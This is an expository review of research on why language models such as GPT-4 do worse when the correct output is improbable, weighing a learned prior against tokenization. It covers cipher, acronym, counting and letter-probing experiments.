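In one of McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl", as expected from the learned prior. Its answers also changed as expected when the cipher was rot-10, which is rarer than rot-13. They differed from the correct sentence by an average of 68.4 single-letter edits, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and included several well-known sayings, such as "To be or not to be".

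Other errors look more like slips. When GPT-4 had to encode "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily" in rot-13, it produced ciphertext that decodes to "govance", "frustring" and "dayly". A preference for common English doesn't explain these, but skipping a piece in the middle of a word would explain the first two. In another task, GPT-4 had to join the first letters of seven words, which spell "UNCLEAR". It wrote "UNCLERA", which is surely the less probable string. These are single examples, so they show only that such errors happen.

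When a model writes a common word in place of a rare one, the error is also weaker evidence of the learned prior's influence than it seems. If tokenization hid the letters of "bjy" from GPT-4, "own" would still be the obvious guess, but the tokenizer would have caused the uncertainty. Tokenization also gives common words an advantage.

An experimenter could separate the tokenizer's head start from the learned prior by using word pairs in which the less probable word has fewer tokens. For example, a sentence might call for a long technical term where a short everyday word with a similar spelling would make no sense. If the correct answer is the short word, the learned prior should lead the model to write the technical term by mistake, while the head start should make that error less likely.

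### Biases in measuring output probability

All of these predictions need an estimate of an answer's probability, which usually comes from a model with its own tokenizer. McCoy and colleagues matched the token counts of their materials for GPT-4 but estimated the materials' probabilities with GPT-2. Two words that are one token each for GPT-4 might take one and three tokens in GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, and GPT-2 might then rate the second as less probable partly because of the split. GPT-2's split wouldn't make the second word harder for GPT-4, but it would make the measure of output probability less accurate.

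Estimating an answer's probability by counting its occurrences in a corpus avoids the effect of token splits. For their counting task, McCoy and colleagues measured how often each number appears in a billion words of web text. Counts work for numbers and common words, but most full sentences don't appear in any corpus, so estimating their probability requires a language model.

The prompt also affects how probable an answer is. When GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 message that began "This decision was influenced by", it wrote "This decryption was engineered by". Out of context, "decryption" is much less probable than "decision", but the prompt was about ciphers. Estimating the sentence's probability without the prompt leaves out this effect.

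For single words, the result also depends on where the space goes. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the token " sun" marks the start of a word but not its end, and the next token could be "flower". If a model gives " sun" a probability of 0.010 and continues it into a longer word 30% of the time, the probability of the complete word "sun" is 0.007. To calculate this, a researcher multiplies the token's probability by the probability that the next token starts with a space or punctuation, or that the text ends. Without that step, the researcher overestimates the probability of words that also begin longer words. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite several exact methods for such conversions, including one for words by Pimentel and Meister (2024). A word on its own can also have different probabilities with and without a space in front.

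Researchers often divide the logarithm of a text's probability by its length, because longer texts are nearly always less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens can reverse a ranking, because it raises the scores of words that are split into many tokens. Suppose a common word is one token with a probability of 0.01, and a rare name is four tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, since the first piece nearly determines the others. The name's total probability is about 0.0007, which is 14 times lower than the common word's. But its average (the geometric mean) is 0.16 per token, against 0.01 for the common word, so the name looks far more probable.

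Dividing by bytes or characters is better because their number doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but the tokenizer still influences the score, as the untrained models show. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can be neutral in every respect. Ideally, a score would rate the true distribution of text above all others, rate two models equally if they make the same predictions, and rate all untrained models equally. But untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, so a score that rates them equally must either ignore a real difference between predictions or depend on which tokenizer produced them. A researcher can subtract the advantage each tokenizer gives before training, but the result then measures how much the model has learned instead of the probability it assigns to the text.

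The last bias appears when someone asks a model for the next character. Phan and colleagues illustrate it with strings of the letters A and B, using a vocabulary of "AA", "A" and "B". The tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Suppose A is followed by another A half of the time. If a prompt consists of the single token "A", a perfectly trained model predicts B with certainty, because the tokenizer would have combined two As into "AA". More training data doesn't help, since the prediction is correct for the tokenized text, even though B follows A only half of the time in the original strings.

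The same problem could spoil a test with "owl" and "own". A researcher might give the model a sentence ending in " ow" and compare the probabilities of "l" and "n" as the next token. If " owl" and " own" are both single tokens, neither "l" nor "n" would follow the token " ow" in ordinary training text. Both probabilities should then be close to zero, and their ratio would be little evidence of which word the model finds more likely.

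Phan and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. For tokenizers that take the longest match, their method goes back to the last token that cannot be part of a longer one, then adds up the probabilities of the continuations that spell the given letters. They derive a separate version for BPE. In a test on artificial strings of As and Bs, the method recovered the true probabilities, while the usual calculation did not. Lesci and colleagues accept that the mismatch exists but attribute it to people misusing the tokenizer on unfinished text, not to a bias of the model.

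## Experiments that hold token counts equal

The most direct way to separate the effect of the learned prior from that of the tokenizer is to compare answers that differ in probability but have the same number of tokens. McCoy and colleagues designed most of their 2023 experiments this way. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a tokenizer, so one set of matched materials could be used for both. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the accuracies below don't show what current models can do. The comparisons between probable and improbable answers are still evidence about what causes the effect.

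### Three matched sets of sentences

The high-probability set has 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. On June 16, 2023, McCoy and colleagues downloaded the site's 50 newest articles, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used GPT-2 to rank the sentences by each one's most surprising token and took the 100 least surprising, leaving out any with grammatical errors, unfamiliar names, or violent or sexual content. The set is therefore more predictable than ordinary news prose, which probably makes the gaps between the sets wider than for typical text.

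For the medium-probability set, they replaced words in these sentences using RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. They hid one token at a time, and RoBERTa assigned a probability to every possible replacement. The replacement had to be improbable without being absurd, so they skipped the most likely candidates, which together made up 90% of the probability, and the least likely, which made up the last 5%. It also had to have as many characters as the original token. If nothing qualified, they kept the original token. The finished sentence had to have the same number of tokens as the original sentence under GPT-4's tokenizer. They usually generated 20 versions of each sentence and picked the least probable one that was still grammatical. For example, "In a word, everything has been complicated there" became "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily".

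For the low-probability set, they shuffled the words of each medium sentence except the first and last, which kept the opening capital letter and the final full stop in place.

These are the averages for the rot-13 task:

| Set | Characters | Tokens in English | Tokens in rot-13 | Log probability of the English | Log probability of the rot-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.4 | −58.4 | −302.6 |
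| Medium | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.8 | −86.3 | −304.5 |
| Low | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.8 | −144.5 | −306.9 |

GPT-2 estimated the log probabilities. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical sentence in the low set is about 10³⁷ times less probable than a typical one in the high set, even though the number of English tokens is the same.

The table also shows that improbable sentences have more fragmented ciphertext, but only by 0.4 tokens in 46. If errors accumulate over the tokens a model reads, as they might over the tokens it writes, the extra 0.4 tokens would lower GPT-4's accuracy from 51% to just under that. Its actual accuracy on the low set was 13%.

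GPT-4 scored only if it got the whole sentence right, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per token. If its errors were independent, an accuracy of 51% over 19.7 tokens would mean it got about 97% of the tokens right, and an accuracy of 13% would mean about 90%. Under that assumption, the low-probability sentences roughly tripled GPT-4's error rate per token.

### What the regressions control for

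Sets that match on average still contain sentences of different lengths. A longer sentence has more tokens, a lower total probability and more places where the model can make a mistake, so probability would correlate with accuracy even if only length mattered. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a correct answer change with one variable while the others stay fixed. For rot-13 they used five variables: the log probabilities of the input and output, the number of tokens in each, and the number of characters, which is the same for both.

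A regression of this kind becomes unreliable when its variables are too closely correlated. The variance inflation factor measures this correlation. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variation that the other variables predict. A factor of 1 means the others predict none of the variation. At a factor of 5, the limit that McCoy and colleagues set, they predict 80% of it, and it is hard to tell from the regression which variable matters.

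The factor for output probability was below 1.6 for rot-13, at most 2.7 for Pig Latin (a children's code described below) and at most 3.3 for word-order reversal. Output probability had a significant effect for both models in all three tasks. The weakest result was for GPT-3.5 on rot-13, where chance alone would produce a relation this strong less than once in 10,000 times (p < 10⁻⁴).

Article swapping failed the collinearity check because its input and output are nearly the same text, which gave their probabilities variance inflation factors above 10. McCoy and colleagues dropped input probability from that regression, so output probability represents both.

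A significant coefficient does not show what share of the effect is due to tokenization. The appendix to the preprint gives p-values for output probability, but no coefficients for the token counts and no estimate of how far accuracy would fall if only those counts changed. This hardly matters for the gap between the sets, since the number of tokens barely differs between them and cannot explain it. The regressions are even less informative about tokenization's share in ordinary use, where rare answers tend to have more tokens, because McCoy and colleagues removed the variation needed to measure it when they matched the sets on token count.

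### Accuracy on four sentence tasks

McCoy and colleagues used the same method to make sentences for three other tasks. In Pig Latin, the speaker moves the first consonants of each word to its end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". In all three sets, the Pig Latin inputs averaged 40.8 tokens and the answers averaged 17.6.

The last column below compares the odds of success (right answers per wrong answer). For rot-13, GPT-4's odds were about seven times as good on the high set as on the low set.

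| Task | What GPT-4 must do | High set | Low set | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Shift every letter | 51% | 13% | 7 |
| Pig Latin | Move letters back to the start of each word | 83% | 28% | 13 |
| Word-order reversal | Put the words in the opposite order | 97% | 53% | 29 |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% | about 240 |

With 100 sentences in each set, chance could have produced only a small part of these gaps. The 38-point drop for rot-13 has a margin of error of about 12 points. The figure of 240 for article swapping is very rough because it depends on two correct answers out of 100.

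The gaps are widest in word-order reversal and article swapping, the two tasks that require no spelling. If the output-probability effect arose mainly because tokenization hides letters from the model, the gaps should be wider in the tasks that do require spelling. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the ranking is only suggestive.

### The same tokens in a different order

Two answers with equal token counts can still differ in how familiar their tokens are. The medium set contains a few invented words, as in "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." This sentence is the same length as "First, she just posted to her Instagram story" from the high set, so RoBERTa apparently replaced "she" with "Ann", and "just" and the space before it with "athon". GPT-4 had probably rarely or never written "Annathon", and it decoded the name as "Annabeth". Most replacements are ordinary words,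 such as "dogs" and "jungle", but GPT-4 might still do worse on the medium set than on the high set partly because some tokens or combinations of tokens are unfamiliar.

Comparing the medium and low sets avoids this problem. The low sentences have the same tokens as the medium ones in a different order, in both the English and the ciphertext. Yet the log probability of the English falls by 58 units from medium to low, about twice the difference between the high and medium sets. If accuracy also falls, neither the number of tokens nor the familiarity of individual tokens can be the reason.

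McCoy and colleagues report that accuracy rose with output probability across the three sets in all four tasks. For decoding, they plot the medium-set accuracies but do not state the numbers, so readers cannot tell from the text how much of the drop from 51% to 13% came from replacing words and how much from shuffling them. Anyone could calculate this split from the models' responses, which the team has published on GitHub. It would be more useful than the overall drop they emphasize for separating the effect of the prior from that of the tokenizer.

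GPT-4's mistakes on shuffled sentences support the same conclusion. In the reversal task, it correctly produced "True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings", which comes from the medium set. When the correct answer was the matching sentence from the low set, "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings", GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings". It included every word but put "he" one place too early, where it sounds a little more natural.

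GPT-4 made a larger error on an article-swapping task. The correct answer was "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in", but GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in". It only had to copy the input and move a few articles, but it rearranged the words into something close to a sentence and replaced "he" with "them". Errors of this kind are expected from the learned prior. Tokenization doesn't obviously explain them, because the correct tokens were all in the prompt.

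Shuffling also makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-4 is sensitive to grammar in particular or to word sequences in general. GPT-4 would have learned either sensitivity from text.

### Acronyms with two tokens

McCoy and colleagues controlled tokens most tightly in their acronym task. The model must join the first letters of seven words into a word in capitals. For example, "salient tribune outlast parades panache emerald dweller" gives "STOPPED". Every input word and every answer had seven letters and two tokens. They also matched each word with the word in the same position in the other conditions, so that both split after the same letter, in case some split points are harder than others.

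The researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each answer was in the sentence *The word is "…"*. They included the closing quotation mark in the calculation to exclude longer words that begin with the answer. They sorted the answers into five groups by probability and tested each model on 1,000 lists per group. The input words always came from the most probable group.

| Model | Most probable answers | Least probable answers | Ratio of the odds |
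|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 18% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 67% | 1.6 |

Both differences are highly significant, but GPT-4's is much smaller than its differences on the sentence tasks. The sentences also had matched token counts, so the smaller difference here is not evidence that tokenization caused part of the larger ones. A likelier reason is that single words differ less in probability than whole sentences do. Using only two-token words narrows the range further, since it excludes the most common words, if they are single tokens, and many of the rarest, which have three or more.

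Here too, the tokens may differ in familiarity. A rare word in capitals is a pair of tokens that the model has seldom written in that order, and the individual tokens may be rare as well. In one case, GPT-4 wrote "GAMENIL" when the answer was "GAMELIN", a rare name. Because "GAMENIL" is no more plausible as a word, the error looks more like a mistake in combining unfamiliar tokens than a preference for common words.

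Another version of the task tested whether unfamiliar tokens are a problem when the model only has to read them. The answers were always common words, while the input words ranged from common to rare. To spell "TOASTER", a model might receive "trundle octopus archaic stooped tabling esquire retrace" or "trapelo ottaway amiably scholle troiani esqueda royster". All of these words have seven letters and two tokens. The rarer input significantly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, but its effect on GPT-4 was not significant (p = 0.092). So GPT-4 could find the first letter of an unfamiliar word about as well as that of a familiar one. The experiment cannot rule out that writing unfamiliar tokens is harder than reading them.

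### Counting to common and rare numbers

In the counting task, every answer is a single token for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models cannot make mistakes in combining tokens. McCoy and colleagues gave them 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100, made up of either words or letters.

Longer lists are harder to count, and larger numbers are also rarer in text. To separate size from frequency, they calculated how closely accuracy followed each. The table gives the rank correlations without their signs, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

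| Task and model | Correlation with the number's size | Correlation with its frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Words, GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Words, GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Letters, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Letters, GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Frequency was a better predictor than size in every case, though only slightly better when GPT-3.5 counted letters. In a regression with both variables, size no longer had a significant effect on counting words, but it still did on counting letters.

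In a more controlled test, they then looked for numbers at least twice as frequent as each of the two numbers below and the two above, and found twelve: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. The neighbours of 30, for example, are 28, 29, 31 and 32, which average 30, so the common numbers and their rarer neighbours were equally large on average. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers, whether they were counting words or letters (p < 10⁻¹⁵ in all four cases).

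The models may do better on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29 because they guess "30" when the count is uncertain, rather than because they count 30 items more accurately. A model that answered "30" to every list of 28 to 32 items would be right on all the lists of 30 and wrong on all the others. GPT-4 gave "30" for a list of 29 letters. The Bayesian account predicts that models will guess a common number when the count is uncertain, so this possibility doesn't weaken the evidence for the learned prior.

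The token for 100 is more familiar than the token for 83 because the number 100 is more common in text. For a one-token answer, the frequency of the token and the frequency of the number are nearly the same, so token familiarity is not a separate explanation here either.

### Errors that replace unlikely words

The sentences in which GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl" came from a test in which McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of the high-probability sentences to an implausible word at most two single-letter edits away. They then asked the models to decode the rot-13 versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the plausible original more often than the correct answer, both when the researchers compared the complete answer and when they compared only the changed word.

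GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others", "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility", and "monument" into "moment". However, it correctly decoded "thanking" in a sentence where "thinking" would have been more natural. In another sentence, it kept the planted phrase "mail challenge" but wrote "relationships" for "relationship", an unrelated mistake.

Unlike the three main sets, these sentences were matched only in spelling. The planted word could have more tokens than the original, or rarer ones, so the tokenizer may have contributed to some of the errors. Counting mistakes in the opposite direction, such as "owl" for "own", would also make the test stronger.

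People make similar corrections without a tokenizer. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which participants read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". They often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people decoding the planted sentences would also write "own" for "owl", but they did not test this on people. Overall, they expect people to rely less on probability in mechanical tasks than language models do.

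### Decoding compared with encoding

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences from rot-13 but encoded only 21% of them into it. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. Decoding turns improbable text into probable text, and encoding does the opposite, so a model affected mainly by the probability of its input should do better at encoding.

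They consider whether encoding might be harder than decoding. In rot-13, two shifts of thirteen bring each letter back to where it started, so encoding and decoding are the same function. People usually describe encoding as counting forward through the alphabet and decoding as counting backward, which if anything should make encoding easier.

Encoding these sentences also requires writing 2.4 times as many tokens as decoding them, close to the ratio of 2.3 for the enciphered speech. A constant error rate per token therefore still predicts GPT-4's encoding accuracy well (20%, against an actual 21%). For GPT-3.5, whose decoding accuracy was 21%, it predicts an encoding accuracy of 2.5%, and the actual figure was 2%.

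The formula does not fit the results for the low-probability sentences. GPT-4 decoded 13% of them, so the formula predicts an encoding accuracy of less than 1%. GPT-4 encoded 11%, although encoding still required 2.4 times as many tokens. The learned prior explains this better. The answer in decoding is a very probable sentence in the high-probability set and a jumble in the low-probability set. The answer in encoding is always ciphertext, with a log probability of about −300 in every set. The choice of sentences should therefore affect decoding much more than encoding, as it did in GPT-4's results.

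Decoding has the same advantage in other tasks, in which the number of tokens changes little or not at all. In the table, "altered text" means the version that is not normal English.

| Altered text | Tokens in English and altered text | GPT-4 writing English | GPT-4 writing altered text | GPT-3.5 writing English | GPT-3.5 writing altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 19.7 and 46.4 | 51% | 21% | 21% | 2% |
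| Reversed word order | 19.7 and 20.0 | 97% | 86% | 74% | 46% |
| Articles one word too late ("for moment a") | equal | 83% | 57% | 65% | 23% |
| Articles one word too early ("a for moment") | equal | 62% | 5% | 32% | 1% |

Each row compares the same pair of texts in both directions. Both models always did better when they had to write the normal English, even if the only change was to move an article past one word. GPT-4's odds of success were about four times as high in that direction for rot-13 and five times as high for reversed word order. A gap of this size can therefore occur without fragmentation. Fragmentation may still contribute to the gap for rot-13, where the ciphertext is both improbable and split into many tokens.

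The two article-swapping rows come from extra experiments that McCoy and colleagues ran because their regression could not separate the effects of input and output probability. The models did worst when they started from a correct sentence, the opposite of what we would expect if normal English in the input helped. In both directions, articles that come too early were also harder than articles that come too late, so output probability was not the only influence.

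Equal token counts are also a weak control in the encoding task. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences, 10% of the medium ones and 11% of the low ones. All of the drop came when McCoy and colleagues replaced words, which changes the tokens, and none when they shuffled them, which keeps the tokens the same. They suggest that GPT-4 may have memorized the rot-13 forms of particular words without learning the cipher systematically. It would then encode "everything" more reliably than "governance". But the ciphertext of a rarer word may also consist of less familiar tokens, even if their number is the same. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain because the difference is only 11 sentences in 100.

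### Models with other tokenizers

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Output probability had a significant effect in 23 of the 25 tests (five models on five tasks). The exceptions were Gemini on rot-13, where it got nothing right in any set and so could not do worse, and Claude 3 on acronyms (P = 0.38).

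The added models use other tokenizers, but the article describes only one set of sentences for all five models, so token counts may not match exactly for Claude 3 or Llama 3. Including input and output lengths in the regressions should reduce this problem. The comparison between medium- and low-probability sentences is even safer, because shuffling the words leaves the tokens the same under any tokenizer whose tokens don't cross word boundaries.

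Acronyms are the task most exposed to uneven token counts, because one token more or less is a large change in a two-token word. If uneven counts caused much of the output-probability effect, the effect should have grown in models for which the words were not matched, but in Claude 3 it disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the tokenizer explanation, because it is a single exception and the task may have been too easy for Claude 3 for a difference to appear.

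Counting gave more consistent results. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy on lists of words correlated more strongly with a number's frequency than with its size. For Claude 3, the correlations were 0.85 with frequency and 0.66 with size, almost the same as for GPT-4.

Probability still affected accuracy when the prompt contained more examples, and it also affected a newer type of model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on shift ciphers fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. These papers all come from the same group and use overlapping materials, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication with newly matched sentences would be.

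## Tests of whether models can use the letters inside their tokens

McCoy and colleagues matched token counts, but the model still does not see the letters inside each token. Researchers test separately whether a model knows how its tokens are spelled and whether it can use that spelling in another task. For the output-probability effect, it also matters whether a model has more trouble with the letters in rare strings than in common ones.

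### Equal and unequal access to letters

Suppose a model's only errors come from the letters hidden inside its tokens, and it fails on 30% of sentences, whether they are probable or improbable. Its accuracy will be 70% on both sets, so there is no output-probability effect. Hidden letters can produce that effect by themselves only if they cause more errors when the answer is improbable. For example, if the model still failed on 30% of probable sentences but failed on 60% of improbable ones, its accuracy would be 70% on the probable set and 40% on the improbable set.

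This reasoning assumes that a model gets a word wrong whenever it can't work out the letters. But a model with a learned prior can guess the word from context, and its guess is more likely to be right in an ordinary sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails to work out one word in ten in both ordinary and shuffled sentences, and that its guesses for those words are right 60% of the time in ordinary sentences and 5% of the time in shuffled ones. It would then get 96% of the words right in ordinary sentences and 90.5% in shuffled ones. If each sentence had twenty words, it would get 44% of ordinary sentences and 14% of shuffled ones fully correct, not far from GPT-4's 51% and 13% on rot-13. Without guessing, both figures would be 12%.

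In this example, the model has equally poor access to the letters in both kinds of sentence. The gap comes from the prior, but it would disappear if the model could always access the letters. Tests of letter access are therefore informative even if they find no difference between common and rare strings, because they show how often a model has to guess. Poor letter access cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4's widest gaps were in tasks that require no spelling.

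### Spelling words on request

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list the letters of 1,000 words, separated by spaces, which forces a model to write each letter as its own token. They drew the words at random from the Pile, a large text collection. Each word was lowercase and was a single token both with and without a space in front. GPT-4's only mistake was "b e c k e n d" for "backend". GPT-3.5 scored 98.1%, but in 17 of its 19 mistakes it had only used hyphens instead of spaces. McCoy and colleagues counted those answers as correct, which raised its score to 99.8%.

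Words that are a single token in both forms are mostly common, so the test doesn't show how well the models know the letters of rarer tokens, or of fragments such as "encod". Spelling a word is also easier than decoding one. To decode rot-13 without writing down any steps, a model must work out the letters in each piece of ciphertext, shift them, and find the token that the shifted letters spell. Tokenization may therefore still make rot-13 harder, as McCoy and colleagues concede, even for models that spell almost perfectly.

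### Spelling in token embeddings

When a model receives a token's entry number, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of at least several hundred numbers learned in training. Any knowledge of spelling that belongs to the token itself, rather than to its context, should be in the embedding. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) looked for this knowledge with a probe, a small separate network trained to extract one kind of information from another model. They trained the probe on 32,000 tokens to write each token's letters in order from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others.

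The probe spelled 32.9% of the test tokens exactly for GPT-2 Medium and 31.8% for RoBERTa Large. Some of these successes came from related words in the training set, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed training tokens that were similar to a test token or shared its dictionary form, the scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, the probe spelled nothing correctly. Its wrong answers for real embeddings were often close, such as "Redd" for "Reed" and "breach" for "break".

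Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) ran an easier test in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know*. They trained one probe for each letter of the alphabet to tell whether a token contains that letter. On a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gets about 50, the probes scored 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 84.3 for GPT-2. The probes did nearly as well on the second letter of a token as on the first, so the models had not just learned first letters from alphabetical lists.

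Models have to learn spelling from the surrounding text, and grammar can help. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with roughly 12% of all words, so knowing that a word is an adverb helps predict whether it contains a "y". But when Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only grammatical information, the best score was 61, so grammar accounts for only a small part of the spelling information in the embeddings.

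Variation in how the tokenizer splits related strings is a more promising source of models' knowledge of letters. The GPT tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one. It splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". These strings occur in similar contexts, and a model that knows their letters can treat them as the same word without learning each split separately. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 different splits in a sixth of the Pile. To test the idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words re-split at random. Re-splitting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while re-splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred less often. The differences were small, the embeddings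 are much simpler than language models, and Kaushal and Mahowald present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

The two probing studies had different results for rare tokens. Itzhak and Levy divided RoBERTa's tokens into five groups by frequency and found that the probe spelled the more frequent ones better. For GPT-J, Kaushal and Mahowald found that the letters of rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to detect (p = 0.05). Token length could explain Itzhak and Levy's result, because frequent tokens tend to be short and short tokens are easier to spell in full. Itzhak and Levy say they cannot tell whether frequency or length matters more.

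We can infer little about rare words from either result, because a rare word often consists of common tokens. A model could represent the letters of "encod" and "ing" well even if "encoding" seldom appeared in its training data. The exception is a rare string that has its own token, like "SolidGoldMagikarp". Its embedding changed little during training, so it presumably resembles the random numbers from which the probe could not recover any spellings.

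Models may also learn less about spelling than would help them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling information to embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. Itzhak and Levy taught a set of embeddings to spell before training a RoBERTa model with them, but after 1,000 training steps the model predicted text no better than one with random starting embeddings. They suggest that a model can learn what it needs from ordinary text. However, they set only the starting values of the embeddings, which later training could overwrite.

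### Manipulating the letters of common words

A model may be unable to use a word's spelling even if its embeddings contain it. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests this with tasks that most people would find easy. The model must spell words, join separated letters into words, say whether a word contains a certain letter, and edit words, for example by deleting every "e" or swapping two letters. Most of the tasks have a counterpart that uses the words of a sentence instead of the letters of a word. If a model can delete a word from a sentence but can't delete a letter from a word, it has understood the instruction and probably has trouble with the letters.

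Edman and colleagues gave the tasks to models with between 7 and 132 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R+. Each prompt included four worked examples. The models could spell words almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate at saying whether the same words contained a given letter. They also edited letters much less accurately than words. Command R+, for example, was 72.8 percentage points less accurate at inserting letters than at inserting words.

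All these words were among the 1,000 or so most frequent in a huge sample of web text. Poor access to letters therefore affects common words as well as rare strings, and a model decoding a cipher will often have to guess even when the answer is a common word. Larger models did better, but Edman and colleagues saw no clear effect of vocabulary size. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind such failures as still poorly understood.

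### Counting and locating letters

CUTE has few words with more than one token, so it can't show much about the effect of different splits. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) designed a larger benchmark to study this effect. They sampled 175,000 strings from a text collection, with equal numbers of each length from four to ten characters, and asked four kinds of question about them. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, two large Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. They prompted the models to answer with only a number, so the models could not spell the word out first.

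| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | How many times "s" occurs in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | How many there are in "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | Where "e" first occurs in "cheese", counting from 0 (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | Where "n" last occurs in "cinnamon", counting from 0 (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

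The easiest of the four tasks was counting the letters of a word, which people often use to show that language models can't spell. Finding a letter's position was harder, especially for its last occurrence.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly various properties of a string and its tokens correlate with correct answers. Each entry in the table gives the average correlation across all seven models, with GPT-4o's in parentheses. A negative number means accuracy falls as the property increases.

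| Property | Count one letter | Count the different letters | Find the first occurrence | Find the last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | −0.21 (−0.10) | −0.38 (−0.30) | −0.19 (−0.14) | −0.19 (−0.18) |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 (0.01) | −0.14 (−0.11) | 0.00 (0.06) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Characters per token | −0.14 (−0.08) | −0.22 (−0.18) | −0.16 (−0.16) | −0.13 (−0.19) |
| Length of the token that contains the letter | n/a | n/a | −0.23 (−0.25) | −0.15 (−0.26) |
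| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 (−0.34) | −0.23 (−0.10) | −0.31 (−0.17) | 0.07 (−0.13) |

The number of tokens has almost no relation to accuracy, except for a weak one when a model counts different letters. Token length matters more. The length of the token containing a letter best predicted whether GPT-4o could locate that letter, and accuracy fell sharply as the token got longer. The pattern is less clear in the other models. On average, a letter's position predicted accuracy better than token length did for finding the first occurrence, and word length predicted it better for finding the last.

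None of these correlations is strong, and one of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether an answer is right. The properties also overlap, since a long token can only occur in a long word. Still, the direction of the correlations is the opposite of what the tokenizer explanation of the output-probability effect requires. Rare strings tend to have shorter tokens than common ones, so their letters should be easier to locate.

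CharBench is a limited test of that explanation. Uzan and Pinter report no correlation between accuracy and how common a string is. The answers are also always small numbers, so the models never have to write a rare string. Some errors may come from a bias toward common answers. Models tended to undercount when they counted one letter, as they would if they often answered "1", which is correct for most letters in most words. When they counted different letters, several models were far more accurate on words with few repeated letters (the correlation reached 0.67 for the larger Llama). Uzan and Pinter conclude that such words are easier, but a model that gave the length of the word would produce the same pattern.

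According to Uzan and Pinter, earlier studies disagreed about how much tokenization matters for tasks with letters. Wang and colleagues (2025), Zhang, Cao and You (2024) and Shin and Kaneko (2024) considered it crucial, while Xu and Ma (2025) and Fu and colleagues (2024) considered it insignificant. Uzan and Pinter object that some of this work forced a different split by inserting special characters between letters, which also makes the text longer and unlike anything in the training data. Their own results suggest that the disagreement comes partly from differences between tasks, because how a tokenizer splits a word has little to do with counting its letters and more to do with locating them.

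### How models rebuild words from separate letters

Giving a model each letter as a separate token may not solve the problem of letters being hidden inside tokens, because the model can regroup the letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave quiz questions to Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B in this form. All three models internally turned the separate characters back into something like the usual tokens. Gemma and Qwen lost less than ten points of accuracy, and Llama lost more than thirty.

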